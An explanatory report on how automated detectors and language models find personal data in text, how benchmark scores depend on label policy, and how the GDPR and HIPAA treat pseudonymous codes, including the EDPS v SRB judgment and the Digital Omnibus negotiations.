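A newer model, GLiNER2-PII, also accepts a short description with each label, so a company could explain what its staff ID numbers look like. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney trained it on 42 labels using 4,910 synthetic texts (*GLiNER2-PII*, 2026). A language model wrote and annotated the texts, and no human validated them. Unlike Privacy Filter, GLiNER2-PII can return overlapping spans, such as a password inside a web address. It tends to mark too many things as names, sometimes including companies, products and ordinary nouns.

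The table below applies four label lists to the invented ticket about the pharmacist. It shows whether each list has a suitable label, not whether the detector would find the text. "Possibly" means it is unclear whether the label's definition covers the text.

| Part of the message | Presidio, built-in types | Privacy Filter | Nemotron-PII | GLiNER2-PII, trained labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-48213 | none | account_number, possibly | employee_id | account_id, possibly |
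| only | none | none | none | none |
| night-shift | none | none | none | none |
| pharmacist | none | none | occupation | none |
| Cork | LOCATION | private_address, possibly | city | city |
| 4829-1037 | none | account_number, possibly | unique_id | none |
| 7f3a-c2e9 | none | none | device_identifier | none |
| Aoife Byrne | PERSON | private_person | first_name, last_name | full_name |
| a.byrne@example.com | EMAIL_ADDRESS | private_email | email | email |

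Nemotron has the broadest list of labels, but its occupation label applies to "pharmacist" regardless of how many pharmacists the site employs. Graehl's detector has an optional label for expressions that refer to a person without naming them. It could mark the whole phrase "the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site", but that description also fits "a customer", which could mean anyone.

### The cost of changing the policy

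To add employee numbers to Privacy Filter's list, a company has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. OpenMed did this to add the 55 Nemotron labels, which raised the number of classes from 33 to 1 + 55 × 4 = 221. OpenAI may have considered a longer list too, since PII Eraser found two unreleased label lists in the filter's source code, one of which has 25 categories, including personal_emp_id and personal_device_id. But OpenAI's *privacy-filter* file listing still showed the original April weights in late August 2026, so anyone who downloaded the model then got the original eight categories.

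Fine-tuning can teach a detector rules that a label like "name" doesn't specify, such as whose names to mark. OpenAI fine-tuned its filter on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions in which only details about the person asking count as PII. Before fine-tuning, the filter also marked other people's details, and its precision was 0.41. After training on a tenth of the available examples, its precision rose to 0.96.

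The number of examples needed depends on the text and on how detailed the policy is. Uppala trained another open model, XLM-RoBERTa, to find PII and compared it with the unmodified Privacy Filter. XLM-RoBERTa overtook the filter after about 500 examples on general English text, about 1,000 on medical text and 100 on customer support messages in French, German and Spanish. These runs used a single label for all PII. With 17 labels and 100 examples, the F1 score on the English text fell from 0.63 to 0.36 because each label had so few examples.

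Language models have made labelling cheap. Graehl estimates that using one to annotate 49,812 additional training texts would cost about $53 at current prices. Staff time will probably cost more, since someone must set the policy, check the annotations and test the new model.

GLiNER can accept new labels without retraining, but it may recognise them poorly. Graehl gave the published GLiNER2 the names in a new list of 31 labels, then trained it on examples. Training raised F1 from 57.4 to 62.8 on one test set and from 50.1 to 58.9 on another. Accepting new labels at run time also takes more computation. Graehl's fixed-label design ran 4.9 times faster than GLiNER2's on an ordinary processor. A company that often changes its list must also test each new version, because adding a label doesn't show how well the model will detect that kind of data.

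### Prompting a model with the legal definition

A large language model can take a whole definition as its instruction. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann, 2025) used GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, in this way to classify table columns rather than spans of text. For each column, the prompt contained the dataset's title and description, the names of all the columns, and the ten most common values in the column being classified. The model answered true or false.

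One prompt concerned absence records from a courier company in Brazil. The column to classify was "ID", with values such as 3, 20 and 28. The other column names, which included age, disciplinary failure and reason for absence, suggested that these numbers stood for employees. A detector that received only the numbers would have had no evidence of this.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with Presidio and with CASSED, a small language model trained to classify one column at a time. They tested the three on four collections:

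- **DeSSI**: 6,272 mostly synthetic columns, from the same dataset that CASSED had trained on.
- **Kaggle and OpenML**: 504 columns from 33 public datasets.
- **MIMIC-Demo-Ext**: 163 columns of de-identified hospital records.

DeSSI came with labels, which the researchers sorted into personal and non-personal. One researcher labelled the other columns by hand, using the GDPR definition of personal data and the context of each dataset. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for personal and non-personal columns.

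| Collection | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI | 0.793 | 0.996 | 0.766 |
| Kaggle | 0.293 | 0.349 | 0.902 |
| OpenML | 0.684 | 0.501 | 0.964 |
| MIMIC-Demo-Ext | 0.662 | 0.724 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o did best on every collection except DeSSI, where CASSED had the advantage of having been trained on similar data. GPT-4o correctly classified coded reasons for absence, and also patients' marital status, which CASSED missed. The researchers credit the added context, which is plausible, but they did not test GPT-4o without it. The public datasets may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

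Presidio's low scores partly reflect how the researchers classified its built-in types. They had to sort these into personal and non-personal, and they classed IP addresses, locations and dates as non-personal. Presidio could correctly recognise a visitor's IP address and still get no credit for finding personal data, although the CJEU held in *Breyer* that such an address can be personal data. The researchers also helped Presidio by tuning its thresholds and reporting its best result for each collection.

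GPT-4o classified some columns that identify people as non-personal, including "userid" and "customer_id.13", probably because of their generic names, according to the researchers. It also missed a DeSSI column of email addresses with the meaningless heading "kzwwskxzgjgc". The researchers consider the rate of missed personal data still too high for practical use. Newer models might avoid many of these errors, but they would not fix a problem in the design itself.

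The prompt covered only half of the legal test: whether each column held facts that came from a person or concerned one, "even if it is not directly identifiable". It omitted the other half, whether someone could identify that person, even indirectly. GPT-4o received no information about who would hold the table or what other records they could consult. The paper gives the example of a device number that becomes personal data when an equipment database is linked to staff records. If the dataset's description did not mention the link, GPT-4o could not take it into account.

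The human labels have a similar weakness. The cabin and ticket numbers of *Titanic* passengers are labelled as personal data, and the researchers mark GPT-4o correct for agreeing. But the GDPR protects only living people, and the last survivor of the *Titanic* died in 2009. The high scores therefore show that GPT-4o is good at recognising columns about people, but not that it can tell whether the GDPR applies.

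Using a large model as a filter also has practical drawbacks. In this study, sample values from every column went to OpenAI's servers, so the check disclosed the data it was meant to assess. A company could run an open model on its own machines instead, but the open language models that Graehl tested were 30 to 1,100 times slower than a small detector at marking spans in text, and less accurate.

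Marking spans also requires exact positions, which language models are poor at counting. Graehl and Uppala both had the model copy out each piece of PII, then used ordinary software to find the copied string in the original text. If the model changes a character while copying, an exact search finds nothing and the PII stays unmasked.

A company could bring the prompt closer to the legal test by adding the missing facts, such as who will receive the text and whether the agent can search the staff directory. Someone would have to supply those facts for each use and update them whenever the agent gained access to another database.

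## What detection scores measure and how far people agree

An F1 score measures how closely a detector's output matches the labels in one test set. Those labels follow a chosen policy, which can be narrower or broader than the legal definition of personal data. The F1 scores OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter, 0.960 on one dataset and 0.545 on another, show how much the choice of policy matters.

### How OpenAI corrected the labels

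The higher score comes from PII-Masking-300k. OpenAI converted the dataset's labels into the filter's eight categories and dropped those that had no counterpart, so missing a type of data the filter was not built to find could not lower its score. OpenAI then used simple rules to remove labels from placeholders such as "Unknown" and to settle cases where the same text had two different labels. The filter's token-level precision against these labels was 0.940 and its recall was 0.980, which gives the F1 of 0.960.

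OpenAI read through the filter's apparent errors and found that many were errors in the dataset. Sometimes the filter had marked a real name that was unlabelled in the dataset. In other cases the filter had correctly left text unmarked that was wrongly labelled as PII. OpenAI tried to correct both kinds of error with another of its models, GPT-5.4.

For the first kind, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to check each disputed span in context for a missing label. It found about 10,000 missing labels in 8,000 examples. Human reviewers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with all of them. OpenAI then stopped counting those spans as false alarms, which raised precision to 0.968 and F1 to 0.974. For the second kind, GPT-5.4's classifications matched the human reviewers' only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not change those labels.

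OpenAI's decision to correct labels in only one direction does not seem self-serving, because the correction it gave up would also have helped the filter by raising its recall. However, GPT-5.4 looked for missing labels only where the filter had marked something, so a name that both the dataset and the filter missed was never reviewed. The filter's true recall may therefore be lower than 0.98.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. If the filter marks "Ben" but not "Morgan", it gets partial credit when tokens are counted but none when only exact spans count. When exact spans are counted, OpenAI's two scores fall to 0.926 and 0.942. Uppala also counted exact spans, on 2,000 examples from the same collection, and got 0.855. The remaining gap probably comes from the choice of examples or from how each tester converted the labels.

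### A dataset that labels only the author

The score of 0.545 is for Privacy Filter before fine-tuning on SPY, the collection of questions that Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov introduced in *SPY* (2025). SPY labels only the asker's own details as PII. If Anna Lind writes that her landlord, Peter Novak, has kept her deposit, and Privacy Filter marks both names, hers counts as a correct detection and his as a false alarm. Under the GDPR, both names would normally be personal data.

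OpenAI attributes the filter's low precision to that rule and its recall of 0.795 to the dataset's unusual account numbers. Training on 1% of the available examples raised F1 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962.

To reach that score, the filter must have learned to leave most other people's details readable. If a company ran the retrained version on tenancy disputes, Peter Novak's name would reach the model provider despite the detector's excellent score. The training raised F1 by more than 0.4 but moved the filter further from the GDPR's definition of personal data for everyone except the author.

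Zaratiana and colleagues tested five detectors on 200 SPY documents and required both the exact span and the right label. Their own GLiNER2-PII had the highest average F1, at 0.471, followed by NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII at 0.391 and Privacy Filter at 0.373. GLiNER2-PII found about 70% of the labelled spans, but nearly two in three of its marks counted as false alarms. One reason is that it marks too many things as names. SPY's rule is probably another, since a landlord's name would count as a false alarm for any detector that correctly found it.

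Zaratiana and colleagues sensibly left out PII-Masking-300k because several public detectors had trained on it. But they describe SPY as naturally occurring text, although its makers call it synthetic. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well GLiNER2-PII works on real questions.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

Whether GLiNER-PII or Privacy Filter looks better depends on whose labels the tester uses. NVIDIA reports a strict F1 of 0.87 for GLiNER-PII on Nemotron-PII, the dataset it trained the model on, but 0.70 on Argilla PII and 0.64 on AI4Privacy. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter scored 0.855 on AI4Privacy's PII-Masking-300k and 0.559 on Nemotron-PII.

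Uppala's comparison includes an older general GLiNER model, GPT-4o and Presidio. None of the four systems was trained on the test data for this comparison, and all scores are F1 on exact span matches.

| Detector | PII-Masking-300k | Nemotron-PII | SPY, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 0.855 | 0.559 | 0.464 |
| GLiNER | 0.577 | 0.538 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.543 | 0.478 | 0.702 |
| Presidio | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.273 |

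GPT-4o moves from third place to first, and label policy is only one possible reason. Uppala observes that GPT-4o often misses exact span boundaries in highly structured text, and the datasets also differ in subject and style. A drop in score from one dataset to another doesn't by itself prove that their label policies differ. The SPY result is better evidence of a policy difference because OpenAI identified the rule behind many of the errors.

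Developers also tend to report a wide lead on benchmarks they built. *Meddies-PII* (2026), which presents a detector for clinical text, reports an F1 of 0.878 for its own model on its own benchmark, compared with 0.540 for Privacy Filter, the strongest competitor. But the model also came first on every outside benchmark in the comparison, so familiarity with the labels can't fully explain its lead.

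Most of these test sets use invented text. *REDACT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of PII in 25 languages, acknowledges that nobody has checked whether detectors would rank the same way on real data. Public collections of real text cover too few languages and types for a full comparison. The best model tested on *REDACT*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of 0.636, even with credit for spans that only partly overlapped the correct ones.

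### From spans to whole documents

A detector can find nearly every span and still miss at least one in most documents. Suppose a case file mentions names 40 times and a detector has a recall of 0.98. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, so more than half of such files would still contain a name.

Tests on real files give worse results. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines software that hides names and signs of race from prosecutors deciding whether to charge someone. For comparison, the researchers ran general detectors on the same kind of case. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases and Presidio in 71.3%, compared with 22.8% for a tool built on GPT-5.4.

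*LeakageBench* (2026) reports leaks per page alongside F1, on 500 images of business documents with about 24 labelled items each. Even the best system left critical identifiers on 96.8% of the pages that contained any, partly because software must first read the text from the image and makes mistakes. For a company that wants to treat masked files as anonymous, leaks per page are a more useful measure than F1, because under the EDPB's draft a dataset stays within the GDPR if even one person in it is recognisable.

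### RedactionBench

Unlike these measures, RedactionBench allows for text that reasonable people would treat differently. The network security company A10 Networks released it in June 2026. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) bases the benchmark on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a phone number in a public directory differs from the same number in a medical record.

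The benchmark has 200 documents, each of a different kind, including tax forms, discharge summaries, pay stubs and server logs. Of these, 101 started from real documents, into which the researchers inserted invented details, and the other 99 are synthetic. A typical document has 108 annotations, compared with three to seven in the widely used synthetic datasets. The researchers labelled the text by hand, with some help from language models, and sorted it into three classes:

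- **Mandatory** text is unsafe to share in any setting, such as a password.
- **Contextual** text may or may not need masking, depending on facts that the document doesn't contain.
- **Safe** text is everything in between, which a detector should leave readable.

The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, treats each class differently:

R-Score = mandatory coverage / (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-alarm penalties)

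Each mandatory item adds to the score the share of its characters that the detector masked, from 0 to 1. A contextual item subtracts nothing if the detector masks all or none of it, and subtracts the share left readable if the detector masks only part. Masking safe text subtracts 1, or 2 if the detector masks an entire stretch of at least three characters between two items. In a document with no mandatory items, contextual items can add points instead, since otherwise no detector could score above zero.

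This fragment, simplified from one in the paper, shows the effect: "Vehicle: 5N1AT2MK4FC824170 2015 Nissan Rogue plate=321ABC". The serial number and number plate are mandatory. The description "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual and counts here as one item of 17 characters.

| What the detector masks | Mandatory coverage | Contextual penalty | False-alarm penalty | R-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and plate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
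| Serial number, plate and the whole description | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| Serial number, "Nissan Rogue", "plate=" and half the plate | 1.5 | 5/17 = 0.29 | 2 | 1.5 / 4.29 = 0.35 |

The first two detectors both get a perfect R-Score, although one leaves the car's description readable and the other hides it. Scoring them equally is fair when the right answer is unknown. But if only one person in a small firm drives a 2015 Nissan Rogue, the description identifies the driver to colleagues, and the R-Score doesn't show which detector hid it.

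### How the models scored

The researchers tested 35 models, two of which turned out to be copies of the same model. The project's web page, A10 Networks' *RedactionBench*, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with a mean R-Score of 0.714, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.659. Privacy Filter came fourth with 0.578, ahead of GLM-5.1, a general model many times its size. The lowest score was 0.095.

The table gives mean R-Scores for the top four models and the best GLiNER model, which the data company Gretel trained. The last column covers 48 documents that the researchers also showed to people.

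| Model | All 200 documents | Legal | Medical | Logs | 48 shared documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Gretel GLiNER | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| People, combined | – | – | – | – | 0.77 |

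Privacy Filter does well on legal and medical documents, where it beats some much larger models. All five models do worst on logs, out of the three document types in the table. Agents that work on company systems often process logs.

To get the human score, the researchers took the most common decision for each character. The comparison with the models is not quite even, because the large general models had instructions to prepare each document "for public release" and a list of things to look for, while the people had to judge for themselves what was sensitive.

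These scores predate the current generation of models. *PrivacyBench V2.5* includes newer models, but it comes from Tonic.ai, which sells de-identification software. GPT-6 Astra scores 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 scores 89.9%, behind Tonic.ai's own product at 95.3%. These percentages are not comparable with R-Scores because the benchmark combines finding PII with replacing each person consistently across files. Newer models would probably do better on RedactionBench than the models tested, at least on mandatory text.

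### How far people agreed

For the human study, the researchers recruited 85 people in the United States, aged 25 to 65 and with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw passages of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents, with the rest of the document visible in grey. After a short tutorial, they decided what was sensitive, given the type of document. They could only mask text or leave it, and they did not know about the three classes.

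| Class | Items | Masked by participants | Pairs who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 590 | 89.4% | 18.3% |
| Contextual | 1,928 | 47.7% | 32.9% |
| Safe | 5,109 | 5.9% | 10.2% |

People thus matched the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of mandatory items and 94.1% of safe ones. The 47.7% figure is how often people chose to mask contextual text, where the R-Score accepts either choice and there was no right answer to match. The paper's abstract nevertheless sets it beside the other two figures as if it were also a rate of agreement with the labels.

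A rate near 50% could mean that people split evenly over every item, or that they all masked the same half of the items and left the rest. The last column separates these cases by using the share of pairs of people who disagree. If *m* people see an item and *k* of them mask it, then *k*(*m* − *k*) of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs disagree. When four people split two against two, 4 of the 6 pairs disagree.

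On average, two people disagreed about contextual items 32.9% of the time. This is much more than for the other classes, but they still made the same choice about two-thirds of the time. An 80 to 20 split of opinion would produce 32% disagreement, and an even split among many people would produce about 50%.

Two features of the study may have inflated the disagreement. First, some contextual items are trivial. In the paper's worked example, two of the three are the quotation marks around a vehicle's serial number, and whether to mask a quotation mark has little to do with privacy. Second, participants received many passages with some text already masked, not always correctly, and different people saw different starting versions. Those who started from a better version tended to finish with a slightly better score (rank correlation of 0.158), so the starting version somewhat influenced their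 choices.

The differences between individuals are harder to explain away. Some participants masked nearly all the contextual text they saw, and others masked hardly any.

### Would clearer instructions remove the disagreement?

A defender of detectors could reply that the participants disagreed because their task was vague. They knew the type of document, but the paper mentions no recipient or purpose. Someone preparing a medical referral for a newspaper should hide more than someone sending it to the patient's new doctor. If the researchers had specified the recipient, the participants might have agreed, and a company could then have written their answers into a label policy.

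Contextual integrity supports this reply, since under that theory the question can't be answered until someone specifies the recipient and the purpose. The split between heavy and light maskers could have arisen because participants imagined different readers, which would also support the reply. It could equally have arisen because some participants were more cautious than others about the same reader. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary what participants knew about the recipient.

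The model results don't show whether a shared purpose led the large general models to the same choices either. These models did have a stated purpose, public release, but the R-Score is the same whether a model masks a contextual item or leaves it, as long as it does so cleanly.

Some disagreement will probably remain even when participants know who will receive the text. Pairs of participants disagreed on 18.3% of mandatory text, which is supposed to be unsafe whoever receives it, so naming the recipient should not reduce that disagreement. Some of it is probably oversight. Experts can also disagree when they know the facts. In the *Breyer* case, the German courts knew who held the visitor logs and why, and the dispute was over which legal test to apply.

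To test this reply, researchers could randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same documents: one that gives only the document type, one that adds the recipient and purpose, and one that also lists the other records the recipient holds. If disagreement on contextual text fell from 33% to around 18%, the level for mandatory text, vague instructions would explain most of the difference between the two. Disagreement seems likely to fall, but how far is a guess until someone runs the test.

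Even full agreement would not make the labels legally correct. Brynjólfsson and colleagues assume that whoever receives the text cannot combine it with outside sources, but the decision in *Breyer* depended on whether such a combination was possible. Annotators might also all decide that E-48213 is safe to leave in the pharmacist's ticket if they are told that the ticket is going to a model provider with no access to the staff list. If the provider acts as the company's processor, however, the number is still personal data under the EDPB's draft, because the company can look up whose it is.

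## Pseudonymous IDs such as employee and case numbers

If a company replaces an employee's name with E-48213, a reader needs the staff list to find out who the record is about. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. It makes records safer to handle, but whether they are still personal data depends on who holds them. The EU's institutions have spent the past year arguing about how the law should state this.

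### What Article 4(5) requires

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as a way of processing personal data that meets three conditions:

1. Nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, such as a lookup table.
2. Whoever holds that additional information keeps it separately.
3. Technical and organisational measures, such as access controls and staff rules, ensure that nobody attributes the data to an identified or identifiable person.

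The first condition applies to the whole record, including fields that never held a name. The pharmacist's ticket fails it because her colleagues can identify E-48213 from the words "the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site". Keeping the lookup table on the second sheet of the same spreadsheet would fail the separate-storage condition. A staff directory that every employee can search would make the last condition very hard to meet.

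A record can therefore contain a pseudonymous ID without being pseudonymised in the legal sense. Ordinary staff numbers make poor pseudonyms because they often appear next to names on badges, payslips and rotas. A random code that the company generates for one export and uses nowhere else is much harder for a reader to match to a name.

The GDPR lists pseudonymisation among the measures a company can use to secure data and to build data protection into its systems. But coded records remain personal data for a company that holds the lookup table. The company still needs a legal basis for using them, and employees can still ask for a copy of their records.

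The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation (Guidelines 01/2025) in January 2025. Under the draft, a company can define the group of people who must not be able to trace the codes back to names, which the draft calls the pseudonymisation domain. The group could be one research team or every outside recipient. The company must keep the lookup table, and anything else that would reveal the names, out of that group's reach.

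Under the draft, coded records remain personal data if someone could combine them with the key by means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use, even if different parties hold the records and the key. Less than eight months later, the CJEU ruled on a case with that arrangement.

### Coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors were owed compensation, and it invited them to comment. They first registered with proof of identity, then submitted their comments through an online form.

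The SRB passed the comments about the bank's valuation to Deloitte, the firm that had carried it out. Each comment had a random alphanumeric code. The SRB could use the code to find the author's registration, but Deloitte had no access to the registration data.

Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed that the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient. The EDPS considered the comments personal data even in Deloitte's hands, because the information needed to identify the authors still existed. The SRB sued, and in April 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the decision. It held that the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte itself could identify the authors and whether the comments related to them.

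The EDPS appealed to the CJEU, which ruled on 4 September 2025 that the comments related to their authors. The Court reasoned that an opinion expresses its author's thinking and so necessarily relates to that person. The EDPS therefore had not needed to analyse the comments' content, purpose and effect.

The Court rejected the EDPS's position on the codes, holding that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal for the SRB, but might not be personal for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protective measures while it worked with the comments nor identify who wrote them in another way, such as by cross-checking them against other information. Cross-checking is a real risk with free text, since someone who writes about losing the savings from a dental practice in a small town could be identified by searching for those details.

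The SRB nevertheless lost on whether it should have named Deloitte as a recipient. As the EDPB recounts in its anonymisation draft, the duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the data is personal for that organisation at that time. The comments were personal data for the SRB when people submitted them, so it had to name Deloitte even if Deloitte could never identify any of the commenters.

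The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a ruling on the SRB's remaining argument, that the EDPS had violated the SRB's right to good administration. The CJEU did not have to decide whether Deloitte could in fact identify anyone, because of how it interpreted the duty to inform.

The judgment concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. The judgment also seems to make part of the EDPB's 2025 draft out of date. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in February 2026 that the EDPB was still working on the final version.

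### When a code identifies someone by itself

The EDPB's 2026 anonymisation draft lists a "reference code" as an example of a direct identifier, alongside a name and an ID number, which seems to conflict with the Court's reasoning. Each comment that Deloitte received had a reference code. If a code always identified a person, Deloitte could have identified every commenter, and the Court would have had no need to discuss lookup tables.

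Under the draft's definition, identifying someone makes it possible to treat them differently, which reduces the conflict. An advertising company that recognises a visitor's code can show that visitor particular adverts without knowing their name, and the EDPB counts the visitor as identified. Deloitte could tell comment A from comment B, but the code gave it no way to treat the commenters differently.

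On this reading, E-48213 is a direct identifier for a manager who can look it up in the payroll system, but not for a stranger who can't. The draft doesn't make this explicit. A regulator who read the list literally would find very few coded records anonymous, regardless of who held them, so the final guidelines should clarify this.

### HIPAA's rule on re-identification codes

The last entry on the Safe Harbor list in HIPAA, an American health law, is a catch-all for unique numbers and codes, but it exempts a code that lets a hospital re-identify its own records. The exemption applies only if the hospital does not derive the code from information about the patient and nobody can translate the code into an identity. The hospital also must not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or reveal how to re-identify the records.

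| Code left on a patient's record | Does the exception allow it? |
|---|---|
| A random code generated for one research file | Yes |
| The patient's initials and year of birth | No, because the code comes from information about the patient |
| The hospital's usual medical record number | No, because the hospital uses it for other purposes, and Safe Harbor lists it separately |

HIPAA does not govern an Irish employer's staff records. If it did, an employee number such as E-48213 would fail its de-identification standard as soon as the payroll system also used the number.

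A record with a permitted code counts as de-identified under HIPAA even though the hospital holds the key and can trace it, but the same record remains personal data for the hospital under the GDPR.

HIPAA's rule doesn't depend on what each recipient knows, but a detector would still need information about how the hospital produced the code. Eight random digits can look the same as a date of birth followed by a ward number, and the text seldom indicates which they are.

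### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Under the proposal's main sentence, reproduced on Mondaq, an organisation would not be holding personal data if it had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person concerned. This is close to what the CJEU had decided two months earlier.

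The next sentence of the proposal departed from the case law by providing that information would not become personal for a company merely because a potential later recipient could identify the people in it. As the EDPB reads the Court's judgments, data do become personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass them to such a recipient. For example, if a broker without any staff lists sells coded staff records to the employers who issued the codes, the records are personal data for the broker under the existing approach but might not be under the Commission's wording.

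The Commission also wanted the power to specify, in consultation with the EDPB, when pseudonymised data stop being personal for some holders. Much of the dispute has been about who should decide that.

Supporters of the proposal include Mikołaj Barczentewicz, whose organisation, the International Center for Law & Economics, had recommended adopting it. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) argues that the legal test should be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone, rather than whether anyone could do so with a hypothetical tool. There is also a practical argument that recipients would have less reason to insist on the removal of names if it never changed their legal position.

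Barczentewicz cares even more about the Commission's power to set criteria. The regulators who make up the EDPB enforce the GDPR, so leaving the criteria to them lets them define their own jurisdiction. The EU's General Court has also dismissed a challenge to an EDPB opinion because such opinions are not legally binding, which makes it hard for a company to contest the EDPB's view directly.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. According to IAPP, they wanted the definition to say what personal data is, "instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission should not decide what stops being personal data after pseudonymisation, because that decision determines where data protection law applies. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize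 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Digital rights groups took the same side. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the fact that an early draft by the member states removed both the new definition and the Commission's power. For employees, the worry is that a company could treat coded records about them as outside the GDPR and refuse to hand them over. According to the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Omnibus as a whole would weaken employees' data protection rights.

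That worry is weaker for an employer that keeps its own staff list, and so can identify its employees under either test, than for an outside firm that scores drivers or warehouse workers by number and can say it has never seen a name. It is unclear whether the Commission's wording would have freed such a firm, because treating workers differently by number may already identify them.

The supporters are right that the main sentence mostly restates the Court's approach, so adding it would have changed less than critics feared. But the sentence about later recipients would have narrowed what counts as personal data, and the critics had good reason to resist it. Neither the EDPB nor the Commission is neutral on who should decide. The EDPB's members would be ruling on the reach of their own powers, and the Commission had argued against a broad view of identifiability in *EDPS v SRB*, as Barczentewicz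 notes.

### The Council's position and the wait for Parliament

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the new definition early on. A majority of national delegations wanted it deleted, according to the Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). In written comments from March, however, collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Sweden supported clarifying the definition and asked to continue the discussion.

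The April note proposed a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation as a substitute. It would have moved part of the GDPR's explanatory recitals into the binding text and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The Council of the EU's 21 May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added a recital under which a company would assess identifiability by its "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Barczentewicz welcomed the word "actual" but pointed out that recitals are not binding.

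By September, the member states had partly returned to the Commission's position. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a draft of 3 September under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The general definition would not change.

After failing to agree on 7 October, the member states' ambassadors settled the Council's position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add text explaining pseudonymisation. But Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls the result a "relative definition of personal data" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation.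 The two descriptions are compatible if the agreed text follows the September draft in putting the relative rule in the article on pseudonymisation and leaving the old definition unchanged.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Rijo reports that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb counted 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that it thought would weaken privacy. Two committees share the file. Aura Salla of the European People's Party leads for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, who has been openly sceptical of the package, leads for the civil liberties committee. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans.

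For now, companies must work with the existing definition and the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. A company that sends coded records to an outside research team has to assess what that team can find out, and would still have to under the Commission's proposal or the Council's September draft.

### How Privacy Filter recognises a number

A detector has a different problem, which is recognizing that a string of digits is an identifier at all. OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on nearby words by generating three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. One set had a clue just before the value, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", another had the clue just after it, and the third contained only the values.

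OpenAI reports these results for account numbers, the category most likely to catch a staff or case number:

| What the filter received | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 0.797 | 0.750 |
| A clue before the number | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| A clue after the number | 0.916 | 0.737 |

Without a clue, the filter still found about four in five account numbers, but its recall on phone numbers was only 0.318, compared with 0.919 when a clue came before the number. The filter may label long numbers as account numbers unless something suggests otherwise. If so, it probably labeled some of the missed phone numbers as account numbers, which would help explain its low precision on account numbers.

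A clue after the number raised recall but not precision. The filter can use words on both sides, so the order need not matter in principle. But people usually write "account number" before the digits, and the training data probably has the same order.

Every test example contained PII, so the precision figures cannot reflect the error that would matter most in company records, which is masking an invoice number, a part number or a meter reading.

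In the email in OpenAI's announcement, the words "the project file is listed under" come directly before 4829-1037-5581, yet the filter masks the number as an account number. This suggests that the filter sometimes applies that label even when the words right before a number point to something else. One example can't show how common this is, though OpenAI evidently considered the output good enough to publish.

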